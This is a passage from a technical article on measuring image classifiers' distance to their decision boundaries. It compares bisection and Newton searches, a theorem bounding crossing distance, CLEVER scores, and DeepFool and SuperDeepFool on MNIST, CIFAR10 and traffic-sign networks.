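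The runner-up is not always the nearest rival. In the two-coordinate example, the original class leads a rival by 6 − 3a − 4b after a change (a, b). If we add a second rival that it leads by 3 − a, the leads at the input are 6 and 3, so the second rival is the runner-up and Fast Outer Boundary moves along the first axis. The margin function at distance t along that axis is the smaller of 3 − t and 6 − 3t, which has a kink at t = 1.5 and reaches zero at t = 2. The first rival takes over there, although the ray was aimed at the second. Closest Boundary finds crossings at 1.2 and 3 on its two rays and returns 1.2, the true boundary distance.

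The second rival has the smaller margin but also a much smaller gradient, so its boundary is further away. If all logit differences are affine, as here, Closest Boundary is always exact and Fast Outer Boundary may not be. If the logit differences are curved, either method can give the shorter distance.

On the ray for rival j, Closest Boundary uses only two of the logits that each forward pass outputs. Using the highest rival logit at each point instead would require no extra passes, and the first crossing on that ray would be at the same distance or closer. However, the margin function would then have kinks, and according to Brau and colleagues, smoothness has a big effect on the accuracy of the estimate.

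Closest Boundary also needs a separate gradient for each rival, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 999 gradients and 999 searches. The searches follow different rays, so they can share only the forward pass at x.

### The halving rule

Both strategies can use any root-finder. Brau and colleagues used Newton's method unmodified, but they changed bisection because g may change sign several times and ordinary bisection may not find the smallest crossing.

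The modification adds a round of tests before bisection. Given a starting distance b and a maximum number of attempts R, the evaluator computes g at b, b/2, b/4 and so on to b/2^R. Bisection then starts from the interval [0, b̃], where b̃ is the smallest tested distance at which g is negative. The idea comes from the Armijo rule in optimization, which repeatedly shortens a trial step until the function has decreased enough.

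This rule can both work and fail on network A, where the rival class has the higher score between 0.9375 and 1.5625 and again after 5.5.

| Test | Distance from b = 5.8 | g | Distance from b = 7 | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 5.8 | −0.075 | 7 | −0.375 |
| b/2 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| b/4 | 1.45 | −0.225 | 1.75 | 0.375 |
| b/8 | 0.725 | 0.425 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

With b = 5.8, the smallest tested distance with a changed sign is 1.45. The interval [0, 1.45] contains only one crossing, so bisection finds 0.9375. With b = 7, the tests at 1.75 and 0.875 fall on either side of the narrow band, and the only negative value is at 7. Bisection therefore starts from [0, 7] and ends at 5.5, as it did without the rule. Starting too far away does not explain this failure, because a starting distance of 8 would have worked, since 8/8 = 1 lies in the band.

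Suppose the label first changes at a and changes back at c. Each test distance is twice the next smaller one. Let s be the largest test distance that doesn't exceed a. The next larger one, 2s, is greater than a and at most 2a. If c is greater than 2a, then 2s lies between a and c, so the rule is sure to find the first crossing (provided that b is beyond a and R is large enough). If c is less than 2a, the whole stretch from a to c can lie between s and 2s, where the rule tests no points. On network A, 2a is 1.875 and c is 1.5625, and the rule misses the stretch whenever a test distance falls between 0.78125 and 0.9375.

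Whether this happens depends on b. If b is random on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a test landing in a stretch with c < 2a is log₂(c/a). This is about 74% for network A, but only 14% for a stretch whose far end is 10% further out than its near end. Dividing by a number smaller than 2 would put the tests closer together. Dividing by 1.2, for example, would put a test in every stretch with c > 1.2a, but would take about 3.8 times as many tests over the same range. An evaluator could run all the tests in one batch, since their distances are known in advance.

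It is easy to miscode this rule as a loop that halves the distance while the label stays changed and stops at the first unchanged label. From b = 5.8 on network A, this loop stops at 2.9 and keeps 5.8 as the far end, and bisection then converges to 5.5. The loop can never improve on ordinary bisection, which runs exactly the same tests starting from [0, b]. Any benefit of the published formula comes from testing *past* an unchanged label. The pseudocode calls a function named Armijo for this step without listing what it does, so an implementer has to work from the formula.

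Following the formula always takes R + 1 forward passes, but not all of them are extra work. The sign is unchanged at the next test point below b̃, so bisection can start from [b̃/2, b̃] and skip its first midpoint.

The rule can also produce a bracket where the starting distance alone would not. On network A, the original class leads at t = 3, but the sign has changed at the next test, t = 1.5. Starting from b = 3.5, every test has the original sign, so the rule finds no bracket even though the ray has three crossings.

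### The stopping rule and the early exit

The bisection in the previous section stops once its bracket is narrow enough. Brau and colleagues instead stop when the margin g at the far end of the bracket lies between −0.00005 and 0, which means the rival leads there by less than 0.00005 logits. Because the search tests the far end, the distance it returns is to an input whose label has changed (or, in Closest Boundary, to one where the chosen rival has overtaken the original class).

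As with rounding errors, the resulting error in distance depends on the steepness of g. It is at most 0.000025 at network A's first crossing and 0.0002 at the crossing at 5.5. The number of steps also depends on the steepness. If the bracket has width w and g has steepness s around the crossing, ⌈log₂(ws/0.00005)⌉ halvings are always enough. For a width of 1 and a steepness of 5 logits per unit of distance, that is 17 halvings.

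This tolerance depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying them all by 10 adds three or four halvings. The rule also needs reasonably precise arithmetic. In bf16, representable values near 10 are 1/16 apart, so with logits of that size the margin can't lie strictly between −0.00005 and 0, and the search would continue to its iteration limit.

Closest Boundary can also stop a search early. Suppose an earlier rival's crossing was at 1.2. If the near end of the current bracket moves beyond 1.2, the current search can't find a closer crossing, so the algorithm moves on to the next rival. Starting from the bracket [0, 7], it needs one step to rule out a rival whose only crossing is at 5, because the first midpoint, 3.5, becomes the near end. It needs six steps to rule out a rival with a crossing at 1.3. Stopping early never changes the result, but the number of steps it saves depends on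 the order of the classes and is largest if the nearest rival comes first.

The published pseudocode needs one correction. It computes the midpoint from one pair of variables but stores the updated ends of the bracket in another. As written, the code would never move the midpoint, so the two pairs must refer to the same two numbers.

### Distances and pass counts on four networks

Brau and colleagues tested the methods on four image classifiers, each trained on a different dataset:

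- MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes), with LeNet, a small network of two convolutional and three fully connected layers, which had an error rate of 1%;
- Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images, 10 classes), with the same architecture and 91% accuracy;
- CIFAR10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes), with the deeper ResNet32 and an error rate of 8.8%;
- GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes), with MicronNet, a compact network similar to LeNet, and an error rate of 1.2%.

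Brau and colleagues could not compute the exact distance to the boundary, so they compared their distances with the shortest one that any of three other searches found for each image. These searches need more computation or are more flexible. The most thorough, the *iterative penalty* method, minimizes the length of the change plus a penalty that applies while the original class still leads. It takes up to 10,000 gradient steps for each penalty weight and uses 12 steps of bisection to choose the weight. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* (DDN) takes gradient steps, projects the result onto a sphere around the input, and adjusts the sphere's radius according to whether the label has changed. *DeepFool* takes steps like Newton's but computes a new direction each time.

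The reference is therefore also an upper bound on the boundary distance. When it exceeds the true distance, the methods under test look more accurate than they are.

The table gives the mean distances from Brau's thesis, which match those in the journal paper. The last column gives the range of average evaluation counts over the four datasets.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | Evaluations |
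|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Outer Boundary, bisection | 1.645 | 0.455 | 0.508 | 2.221 | 16–17 |
| Fast Outer Boundary, Newton | 1.641 | 0.442 | 0.496 | 2.169 | 3–4 |
| Closest Boundary, bisection | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 | 16–17 per class |
| Closest Boundary, Newton | 1.466 | 0.385 | 0.481 | 1.668 | 3 per class |
| DeepFool | 1.526 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1.516 | 2–3 per class |
| DDN | 1.287 | 0.281 | 0.338 | 1.343 | 1,000 |
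| Iterative penalty | 1.198 | 0.261 | 0.289 | 1.262 | 30,162–50,609 |
| Reference | 1.172 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 1.204 | – |

Bisection's evaluations are forward passes, with a single gradient at the start of each search. Each evaluation in Newton's method and the attacks includes a gradient, so the ratio of 17 to 3 overstates the saving in computation.

The passes per class must be multiplied by the number of rival classes. With bisection, Closest Boundary takes about 150 forward passes per image when there are 10 classes, and so nine rivals, and about 700 on the traffic signs, where there are 42 rivals. DDN needs 1,000 evaluations on the traffic signs, each with a gradient, and gets a mean distance about a fifth shorter. Closest Boundary therefore takes little computation compared with DDN only when there are few classes or when it uses Newton's method, which needs about 126 evaluations on the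 traffic signs.

The bisection counts may not include the tests of the halving rule. Brau and colleagues write that Closest Boundary needs on average at most 17 forward passes per class to converge, and Brau mentions a limit of fewer than 20 for one of the methods. Read literally, these figures cover every forward pass, but neither source breaks them down or gives the values of b and R used in the experiments. If the counts leave out the tests, every bisection search took R + 1 more passes than counted.

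Oddly, the count per class is also the same for Closest Boundary as for Fast Outer Boundary, at least after rounding. The early exit should have cut many of Closest Boundary's searches short and lowered its average. Perhaps it rarely triggered early enough to matter, or perhaps a fixed number of halving tests makes up much of the count. A separate comparison, on the images closest to the boundary, gives less rounded figures for Closest Boundary with bisection: 14.73 evaluations per class on MNIST, 15.40 on GTSRB, 16.10 on Fashion-MNIST and 17.04 on CIFAR10.

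With the same strategy and dataset, the mean distances from bisection and Newton's method differ by less than 3%. The choice of ray mattered much more. Even with Closest Boundary, the mean distance from bisection was 25% above the reference on MNIST, 38% on GTSRB, 51% on Fashion-MNIST and 71% on CIFAR10. No root-finder can remove this excess if the search has already found the first crossing on its ray. Searching against every rival class instead of only the highest-scoring one shortened the mean distance from bisection by 25% on GTSRB but by only 5% on CIFAR10, where it also took about nine times as many passes.

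Newton's method had the slightly shorter mean in all four Fast Outer Boundary comparisons. The stopping tolerance is much too small to explain the 0.05 difference on the traffic signs. The most likely explanation is that bisection sometimes converged to a later crossing than Newton's method did, which the halving rule makes rarer but doesn't prevent.

These averages cover only correctly classified images on which the algorithms converged and whose reference distance was below 2 (MNIST and GTSRB) or 0.5 (the other two datasets). That leaves between 5,424 and 8,775 images per dataset. An image on which Newton's method cycled forever, as it does on network B, would be missing from the table. Brau and colleagues don't report how many images they excluded for this reason, so the table gives little indication of how often a search fails.

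### Where Newton's method was less reliable

A mean can also hide a few very bad estimates, so Brau and colleagues used a stricter measure based on the ratio of estimated to reference distance. They set a limit for this ratio, took a random 60% of the test images, and looked for images whose ratio was above the limit. The *reliability radius* is the reference distance of the one closest to the boundary. For all sampled images closer than this, the estimate stayed within the limit.

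They tried limits of √2 ≈ 1.414, 1.461 and 2, of which the first two come from the error theorem. These are the radii for 1.461:

| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest Boundary, bisection | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Closest Boundary, Newton | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Fast Outer Boundary, either | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

On CIFAR10 with Closest Boundary, bisection's estimates held for distances up to 0.13, a radius that covers 852 test images. The radius for Newton's method was 0.01 or less (the table rounds it to zero), so it covers almost no images. Relaxing the limit to 2 raised bisection's radius to 0.17, but Newton's still rounded to zero. The gap is similar on Fashion-MNIST, with radii of 0.12 for bisection and 0.01 for Newton's method at a limit of 2.

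Brau and colleagues believe this happens because Newton's method is not guaranteed to find the smallest positive zero, as network A illustrates. However, they don't show the margin function of any image on which it happened.

The explanation also does not account for part of the pattern. The two root-finders give identical radii on MNIST and GTSRB, and with Fast Outer Boundary they do so on all four datasets and at all three limits. But Fast Outer Boundary searches the same ray as Closest Boundary does for the runner-up, and the two margin functions are the same until another rival moves into second place. For an image almost on the boundary, the runner-up is usually the rival with the closest boundary. So if Newton's method jumps over the crossing in one strategy, it should usually do so in the other.

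The measure itself may explain some of this. A single image determines each radius, so one failure very close to the boundary is enough to reduce it to zero, even if the error is tiny. For example, an estimate of 0.009 for a reference distance of 0.004 would exceed even the limit of 2. The mean distances for Closest Boundary on CIFAR10, 0.483 for bisection and 0.481 for Newton's method, suggest that large errors by Newton's method were rare. An evaluator could reasonably ignore them when averaging over a test set, but not when a reliable distance is needed for a particular image.

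The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the root-finder. Bisection used the halving rule to steer it towards early crossings, but Newton's method had no comparable rule. Brau and colleagues didn't test bisection without the rule or Newton's method with it, so the rule may explain more of the gap than bisection does.

Bisection and Newton's method would be easy to combine. On network A with b = 5.8, the halving tests leave the bracket [0.725, 1.45], and a Newton step from 0.725 lands exactly on the first crossing at 0.9375. With b = 7, the tests miss the narrow band, but 0.875 happens to be on the same linear piece as the crossing, so a Newton step from there would also reach 0.9375. An evaluator following the published rule would discard 0.875 because the label there hasn't changed.

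## How far a crossing along the gradient can exceed the boundary distance

On CIFAR10, the mean distance that Closest Boundary found with bisection was 71% above the reference. Brau and colleagues proved a theorem that limits this excess for inputs close enough to the boundary. Let f be the original class's lead over a single rival, d the boundary distance of an input x, and t the first crossing on the ray opposite to the gradient. For every angle α between 0° and 45° there is a distance σ such that all inputs with d < σ satisfy

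d ≤ t ≤ 2cos(α) · d

The first inequality holds for any crossing on any ray. The second is new, and it includes the claim that the ray meets the boundary.

### Where the factor comes from

Let p be the boundary point nearest to x. The proof relies on two properties of a smooth boundary:

- The gradient turns little between x and p. If d is small enough, the ray makes an angle θ of less than α with the shortest path.
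- The boundary is nearly flat around p. Within a distance d of p, it stays inside a slab that extends βd to either side of the tangent plane at p, where β is between 0 and 1.

The input is at distance d from the tangent plane, and the far face of the slab is βd beyond the plane. A ray at angle θ to the plane's normal therefore travels (1 + β)d / cos θ to reach the far face. The rival class scores higher there, so the ray first crosses the boundary before that point.

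However, the slab contains the boundary only within a distance d of p, so the ray must leave the slab while it is still inside this ball. The ray starts on the surface of the ball and leaves it after travelling 2d cos θ. The argument therefore works only if (1 + β)/cos θ ≤ 2cos θ, or equivalently β ≤ 2cos²θ − 1 = cos 2θ. Brau and colleagues set β to cos 2α, the largest value that works for every angle below α. Then 1 + β equals 2cos²α, and dividing by cos α gives the factor 2cos α.

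A smaller angle gives a larger factor because it allows the boundary to bend more. With α near 0°, the ray points almost exactly at p, but β is near 1, so the boundary may bend almost anywhere inside the ball and the ray may have to cross the ball's full width of 2d. With α near 45°, the ray points well away from p, but β is near 0, so the boundary is flat and the factor is 1/cos 45° = √2 ≈ 1.414.

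### How close is close enough

Brau's thesis gives a formula for a distance σ that is sure to work. It depends on the ratio

K = (smallest ‖∇f‖) / (largest ‖∇²f‖)

over a neighbourhood of the boundary. Here ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its norm is the most by which it can stretch a unit vector. K is a distance: the boundary never bends more sharply than a circle of radius K. Writing ρ for the factor 2cos α, the formula is

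σ(ρ) = K · min{(1 − ρ/2)/2, ρ² − 2}

The first term comes from the angle and is zero at ρ = 2. The second comes from the slab and is zero at ρ = √2. The two are equal at ρ* ≈ 1.461, where σ reaches its maximum of about 0.135K.

Lowering the factor from ρ* to √2 reduces it by only 3% but shrinks the guaranteed region to nothing. Raising it has no benefit either. For example, the formula gives a region of only 0.05K for a factor of 1.8, and every input in that region already has the stronger guarantee, with a factor of 1.461.

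For example, suppose the rival class occupies the inside of an ellipse with semi-axes 2 and 1, and the original class leads it by f(a, b) = a² + 4b² − 4. On the boundary, the gradient (2a, 8b) is shortest at the tips (2, 0) and (−2, 0), where its length is 4. The norm of the Hessian is 8 everywhere. K is therefore just under 0.5, and the factor ρ* is guaranteed for inputs within about 0.065 of the ellipse.

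At the input (2.4, 0.8), the ray runs in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), and the margin function is g(t) = 4.32 − 8t + 2.92t². The ray first crosses the boundary at t ≈ 0.740, only 7% more than the boundary distance of 0.692, even though the input is ten times further out than the theorem covers. At (3, 1) the ray has the same direction, but g(t) = 9 − 10t + 2.92t² never reaches zero, so the ray misses the ellipse even though the boundary is only 1.30 away.

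The theorem's bound is very loose inside its region. The gradient's direction can turn by at most 1/K radians per unit of distance, so at d = 0.135K, the edge of the region, it has turned by at most 0.135 radians, or about 8°. The factor ρ* allows for 43°. Using the smaller angle in (1 + β)/cos θ, with the slab's β = d/(2K), gives a factor of 1.08 instead of 1.46. This factor also falls towards 1 as d shrinks. The floor of √2 appears only because the proof links β to α.

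### From a crossing to a robustness test

An input is *ε-robust* if no change shorter than ε alters its label. For any ε below σ(ρ), Brau and colleagues derive two rules from the theorem:

- If t < ε, the input is not ε-robust.
- If t > ρε, the input is ε-robust.

With ε = 0.2 and the factor ρ*, a crossing at a distance below 0.2 rules out robustness, and one above 0.292 establishes it. The test is inconclusive between these values.

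The first rule needs no theorem, because the search has found a label change within ε. The second does need it, and the theorem covers only inputs with d < σ. This looks circular, since d is what the evaluator wants to know. But an input outside the region has a boundary distance of at least σ, which is more than ε, so it is ε-robust anyway. The same reasoning gives a lower bound for every input:

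d ≥ min(t/ρ, σ)

If the ray has no crossing, t counts as infinite. For the input (3, 1) in the example, the bound is then 0.065, which is valid but far below the true distance of 1.30.

The evaluator therefore doesn't need d but still needs σ, which depends on K. Nobody can compute K for a real network, because that requires the smallest gradient norm and the largest Hessian norm anywhere near the boundary, not just near one input. Brau and colleagues note that finding the largest region would require knowing every point where the gradient of f is zero. With several classes, σ has to be the smallest value over all pairs of classes.

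The second rule also requires the *first* crossing, but bisection and Newton's method guarantee only a crossing, which may be a later one. On network A, bisection from [0, 7] returns 5.5. Dividing this by 1.461 would give a robust distance of 3.76, but the label already changes at 0.9375.

### Corners in the boundary

The theorem assumes that f is smooth, is positive outside some ball (so that the boundary does not extend to infinity), and has a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary. Ordinary networks generally don't satisfy these assumptions. ReLU activations put kinks in f, and so does max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values and is used in the LeNet networks in the experiments.

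The assumption about the ball is easy to meet. Real inputs lie in a bounded region, so one can add a function to f that is zero there and grows quickly outside it. For the other two assumptions, Brau and colleagues reply that f can be regarded in practice as the quantized version of a function that satisfies them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can make a kink indistinguishable from a very tight curve.

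Smoothing the kinks lets the theorem apply, but the region it covers may be too small to be useful. The whole change of slope at a kink then happens over a short distance, which makes the Hessian large. At network A's first kink the slope changes by 1.75, so smoothing it over a distance of 0.01 takes a second derivative of about 175. If a kink like this lies near the boundary and the gradient there has length 2, K is at most 0.011 and σ is about 0.0015.

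If the kinks stay, the theorem can fail however close the input is to the boundary. In the earlier example with two rivals, the original class leads its rivals by 6 − 3a − 4b and 3 − a. Fast Outer Boundary finds a crossing at distance 2, but the boundary distance is 1.2, which gives a factor of 1.67. The two boundary lines meet in a corner at (3, −0.75). Moving the input straight towards this corner shrinks the crossing distance t and the boundary distance d in the same proportion. The factor therefore stays at 1.67 arbitrarily close to the boundary, and no positive σ works for ρ*.

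Brau and colleagues extend the theorem to Fast Outer Boundary by applying it to the lead over the highest rival. The example contradicts this extension, even though the lead over each of the two rivals is affine. Closest Boundary avoids the problem in the example because it searches against each rival separately. But a ReLU network can compute the smaller of two leads u and v as u − (u − v)₊, so the lead over a single rival can have the same corner.

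### Testing the bound with attacks

Brau and colleagues could not compute σ, so they estimated it from data as the reliability radius from the previous section, with ρ as the limit. If the reference distances are exact, the true σ cannot be larger than this estimate, because the image that sets the radius already breaks the bound. It can be smaller, because the sample may not include the worst images. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects to a different robustness score because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The same objection applies here.

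To check the estimate, Brau and colleagues attacked every test image with changes no longer than t/ρ*, where t came from Closest Boundary with bisection. They used DDN, DeepFool, a single gradient step, and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back within the allowed length. A successful attack proves that t/ρ* was larger than the boundary distance.

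On MNIST and the traffic signs, no attack succeeded on an image within the reliability radius. A few did on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, but the published counts conflict. The text of both the 2022 paper and the thesis gives one image per dataset. A figure caption in the paper gives one image overall, and the same caption in the thesis gives three for Fashion-MNIST and five for CIFAR10. Even five images would be 0.6% of the 852 CIFAR10 images within the radius.

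However, the low count partly results from how the radius was set. Brau and colleagues used 60% of the same test images to set it, and by definition no image in that sample breaks the bound at a reference distance shorter than the radius. Almost any failure therefore had to come from the other 40%.

### The comparison with CLEVER

The thesis also compares t/ρ* with CLEVER, the score that Goodfellow criticized. CLEVER estimates Weng and colleagues' lower bound from the first section, which is the logit margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. To estimate this constant, Weng and colleagues compute gradients at random points in a ball around the input and record the largest gradient norm in each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima and use its upper end as the estimate. Their experiments used 512,000 gradients for each rival class,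 in 500 batches of 1,024.

Brau limited CLEVER to 20 evaluations per class, slightly more than Closest Boundary needs on average. The table covers only images within the reliability radius. A bound fails if it equals or exceeds the reference distance.

| Dataset | Images | Mean t/ρ* | Mean CLEVER bound | Failures of t/ρ* | Failures of CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 970 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21% | 32.27% |
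| Fashion-MNIST | 715 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR10 | 852 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12% | 48.94% |
| GTSRB | 745 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.54% | 66.58% |

At this budget, t/ρ* is clearly the better estimate, and it takes less computation because each of CLEVER's evaluations includes a gradient. But 20 gradients are only 1/25,600 of the recommended number. So few samples will usually miss the steepest places near the input, which makes the estimated constant too small and the bound too large. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about CLEVER at its intended budget. A full budget would not remove every error, since Goodfellow shows that CLEVER also overestimates the distance under *gradient masking*, where a network's gradients give little indication of nearby label changes.

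The failure rates also cast doubt on the attack test. They correspond to two images on MNIST, four on the traffic signs, and one each on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. No attack had succeeded on MNIST or the traffic signs, yet t/ρ* was too large for six images from those datasets. The reference searches found them, probably because they included the iterative penalty method, which was not among the four attacks. If the images near the boundary were spread evenly over the test set, only about 300 of the 745 traffic signs were outside the sample used to set the radius, and the failure rate among those is a little over 1%.

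### How good the reference distances are

All these checks rely on the reference distances, which are only upper bounds on the true boundary distances, so an image can seem to satisfy the theorem's bound when it doesn't. Even the iterative penalty method, the most thorough of the three reference searches, gives mean distances 2% to 5% above the reference when used alone. It therefore often missed the nearest label change, and the three searches together may have missed it too.

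In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) measured how much attacks overestimate the boundary distance. They ran seven attacks on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10 and kept the shortest successful change for each image. They computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, a solver for ReLU networks, and published the results as a benchmark called UG100. Averaged over nine networks per dataset, the shortest change exceeded the exact distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR10. With faster settings, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%.

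Some networks and attacks gave much larger overestimates than these averages. According to the appendix of *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, the seven attacks overestimated the boundary distance by up to 9.5% on one MNIST network trained to resist attacks. DeepFool alone overestimated it by 22% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR10. The fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount according to the gradient's sign, overestimated it by 44% on MNIST and 32% on CIFAR10. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses the fast gradient sign method for its upper bounds because the method needs little computation.

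It is unclear how well these percentages apply to the experiments of Brau and colleagues. Marro and Lombardi measured the size of a change to an image by the largest change in any single coordinate, not by Euclidean length. Their networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters and at most three layers with weights, and none classified more than 56% of CIFAR10 images correctly, compared with 91% for ResNet32. Marro and Lombardi also left out an average of 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR10 images because the solver had not found the exact distance, and these may well have been the harder cases. The whole process took about 45,000 hours of processor-core time, even for such small networks.

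An error of a few per cent in the reference distance would matter for images near the limit. If the distance is 5% too long, an apparent factor of 1.40 is really 1.47, which is above ρ*. Some of the reliability radii could therefore be too large.

Part of this error may be correctable, because Marro and Lombardi found an almost perfectly linear relation between the attacks' distances and the exact ones, with an average R² (the share of the variation that a straight line explains) of at least 0.99. A correction fitted on some images could remove most of the average excess on others. But fitting the correction requires exact distances, which Brau and colleagues could not compute for their networks.

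## DeepFool and SuperDeepFool: Newton steps that change direction

Closest Boundary and Fast Outer Boundary compute the gradient once, at the input, and follow that direction to the boundary even if the gradient changes along the way. DeepFool recomputes the direction at every step. On the four networks that Brau and colleagues tested, DeepFool's mean distance was shorter than Closest Boundary's on three, including 28% shorter on CIFAR10, and 4% longer on MNIST. Because its path can bend, DeepFool may end well past the boundary and in a poor direction from the input. Bisection corrects the overshoot but not the direction.

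### One equation in many unknowns

With two classes, a boundary point is a solution of f = 0, where f is the original class's lead. This is one equation with as many unknowns as the input has coordinates. Newton's method replaces f near the current point xᵢ with its linear approximation and looks for a change r that satisfies

f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ) · r = 0

With a single unknown, there is one such r. With many unknowns, the solutions fill a whole hyperplane, so the method needs a rule for picking one. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard pick the shortest:

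r = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The step has length |f|/‖∇f‖. Numerical analysts already knew this iteration as the *normal flow method*. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, derive the same step for one equation in n unknowns and warn that the solution it reaches may not be closest to the starting point.

Newton's method on a fixed ray solves the same linear equation, but r has to be a multiple of the ray's direction ν. If θ is the angle between the ray and the line of the gradient, the length of its step is

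|g| / |∇f · ν| = |f| / (‖∇f‖ cos θ)

The ray's step is never shorter than DeepFool's. The two are equal at θ = 0, the ray's step is twice as long at 60°, and it doesn't exist at 90°. On the rays that Brau and colleagues use, θ is zero at the input, so the two methods differ only after the first step.

DeepFool measures each step from the current point, so a shorter step can end farther from the input. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the first step goes to (1, 0), and the linear approximation there puts the boundary on the line where the second coordinate is 1. DeepFool moves to (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the input, although (0, 1) is on the same line at a distance of 1.

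### The stopping rule and what bisection recovers

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. A Newton step may end exactly on the boundary, where the classes tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change to the input by 1.02 to cross it.

The label may have changed long before the last step ended. On network B, where Newton's method alternated forever between 1 and 5, DeepFool stops at 5 and returns 5.1 after the overshoot, which overestimates the true distance of 3 by 70%. On network A, it misses the first crossing, as Newton's method did.

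The ellipse from the previous section shows the same error in two dimensions. This time the original class occupies the inside, with a lead of

f(a, b) = 4 − a² − 4b²

At the input (1, 0.5), f is 2 and the gradient is (−2, −4), of length 4.472. The first step therefore has length 2/4.472 = 0.447 and ends at (1.2, 0.9). There f = −0.68, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. Along this ray the margin function is g(t) = 2 − 4.472t − 3.4t², which crosses zero at t = 0.353. The shortest distance to the boundary is 0.350, so DeepFool's estimate is 28% too large even before the overshoot. Nearly all of the excess comes from the step's length rather than its direction.

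Bisection can remove that part. DeepFool has already established the labels at both ends of [0, 0.447], so the search needs no passes to find a bracket. Nine halvings take 9F and shrink the bracket to a width of 0.0009. Using its far end, 0.353, as the new estimate removes about 97% of the excess. The same correction works after any gradient search, even one that changed direction, because the straight line from the input to the final point is a ray. The corrected distance can't exceed the original estimate, but it may be the distance to a later crossing on that ray.

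### Several classes and the number of passes

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival's boundary at every step. It divides the original class's lead over that rival by the length of the lead's gradient, then moves towards the rival with the smallest estimate. If all the leads are affine, as in the earlier example with two rivals, DeepFool reaches the nearest boundary point in one step, whereas Closest Boundary runs a search for each rival before comparing them.

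The chosen rival class can change from one step to the next, and the search ends when the network predicts any class other than the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the procedure greedy and don't claim that it finds the shortest change.

Brau and colleagues count 2CK forward and backward passes for C classes and K steps, with K around 3. They include a forward pass for every class, but a single forward pass outputs all the logits. Each step then needs one forward pass and C − 1 backward passes, one for the difference between each rival class's logit and the original class's. A final forward pass to confirm the label change brings the total to CK + 1. With three steps, this is 31F instead of 60F for 10 classes, and 3,001F instead of 6,000F for 1,000 classes.

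The backward passes now take up most of the compute. A search on a fixed ray can avoid them by using forward mode, but DeepFool can't. With 1,000 classes, one more DeepFool step takes about as much compute as 500 Newton steps on a fixed ray. Nine bisections add almost a third to the compute with 10 classes and 0.3% with 1,000.

DeepFool's original timings are now mostly of historical interest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that it took 110 milliseconds per MNIST image for a small LeNet on a 2015 laptop, while an older penalty method took over four seconds. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image on a GTX 750 Ti graphics card.

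### Errors of length and errors of direction

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested how far DeepFool's results are from the shortest change. They ran it on 1,000 CIFAR10 images with a ResNet18 network, multiplied each change by a factor γ below 1, and recorded how often the label stayed changed. If DeepFool ended on the boundary, the labels should revert as soon as γ falls below 1, or below 0.98 given the 2% overshoot. The sharp drop came only near 0.9. DeepFool had typically gone about a tenth too far. (In the ellipse example, the label reverts at 0.79.)

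They also scaled each change back to the boundary with a line search and compared its direction with the gradient there. The shortest change is perpendicular to the boundary, like the gradient, so the cosine of the angle between them should be 1. For many images it was well below 1, so DeepFool's direction was also wrong.

Their appendix has figures that help to separate the two errors. It gives distances on CIFAR10 for DeepFool and for SuperDeepFool, their improved version, with and without a final line search:

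| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Robust training, first network | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Robust training, second network | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Robust training, third network | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The line search shortened DeepFool's distances by 15% to 19%, which closed between 30% and 72% of the gap to the last column. The rest of the gap must be due to a better direction. The ellipse is therefore a favourable case, because bisection removes nearly all of the gap there.

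One measurement in the SuperDeepFool paper probably overstates how far DeepFool's direction is off. On a WideResNet, the average cosine between DeepFool's change and the gradient at its *end point* was 0.21. If the boundary were flat, this cosine would put it at about a fifth of the distance DeepFool estimates. But SuperDeepFool's distances on this kind of network were only two to three times shorter than DeepFool's, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Either SuperDeepFool also finds a point much farther away than the nearest one, or the gradient beyond the boundary differs substantially in direction from the gradient at the boundary.

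### The projection step

SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes and then corrects the direction. Let r be the total change so far, and w the gradient, at the end point, of the new class's lead over the original class. The correction replaces r with

(r · w / ‖w‖²) w

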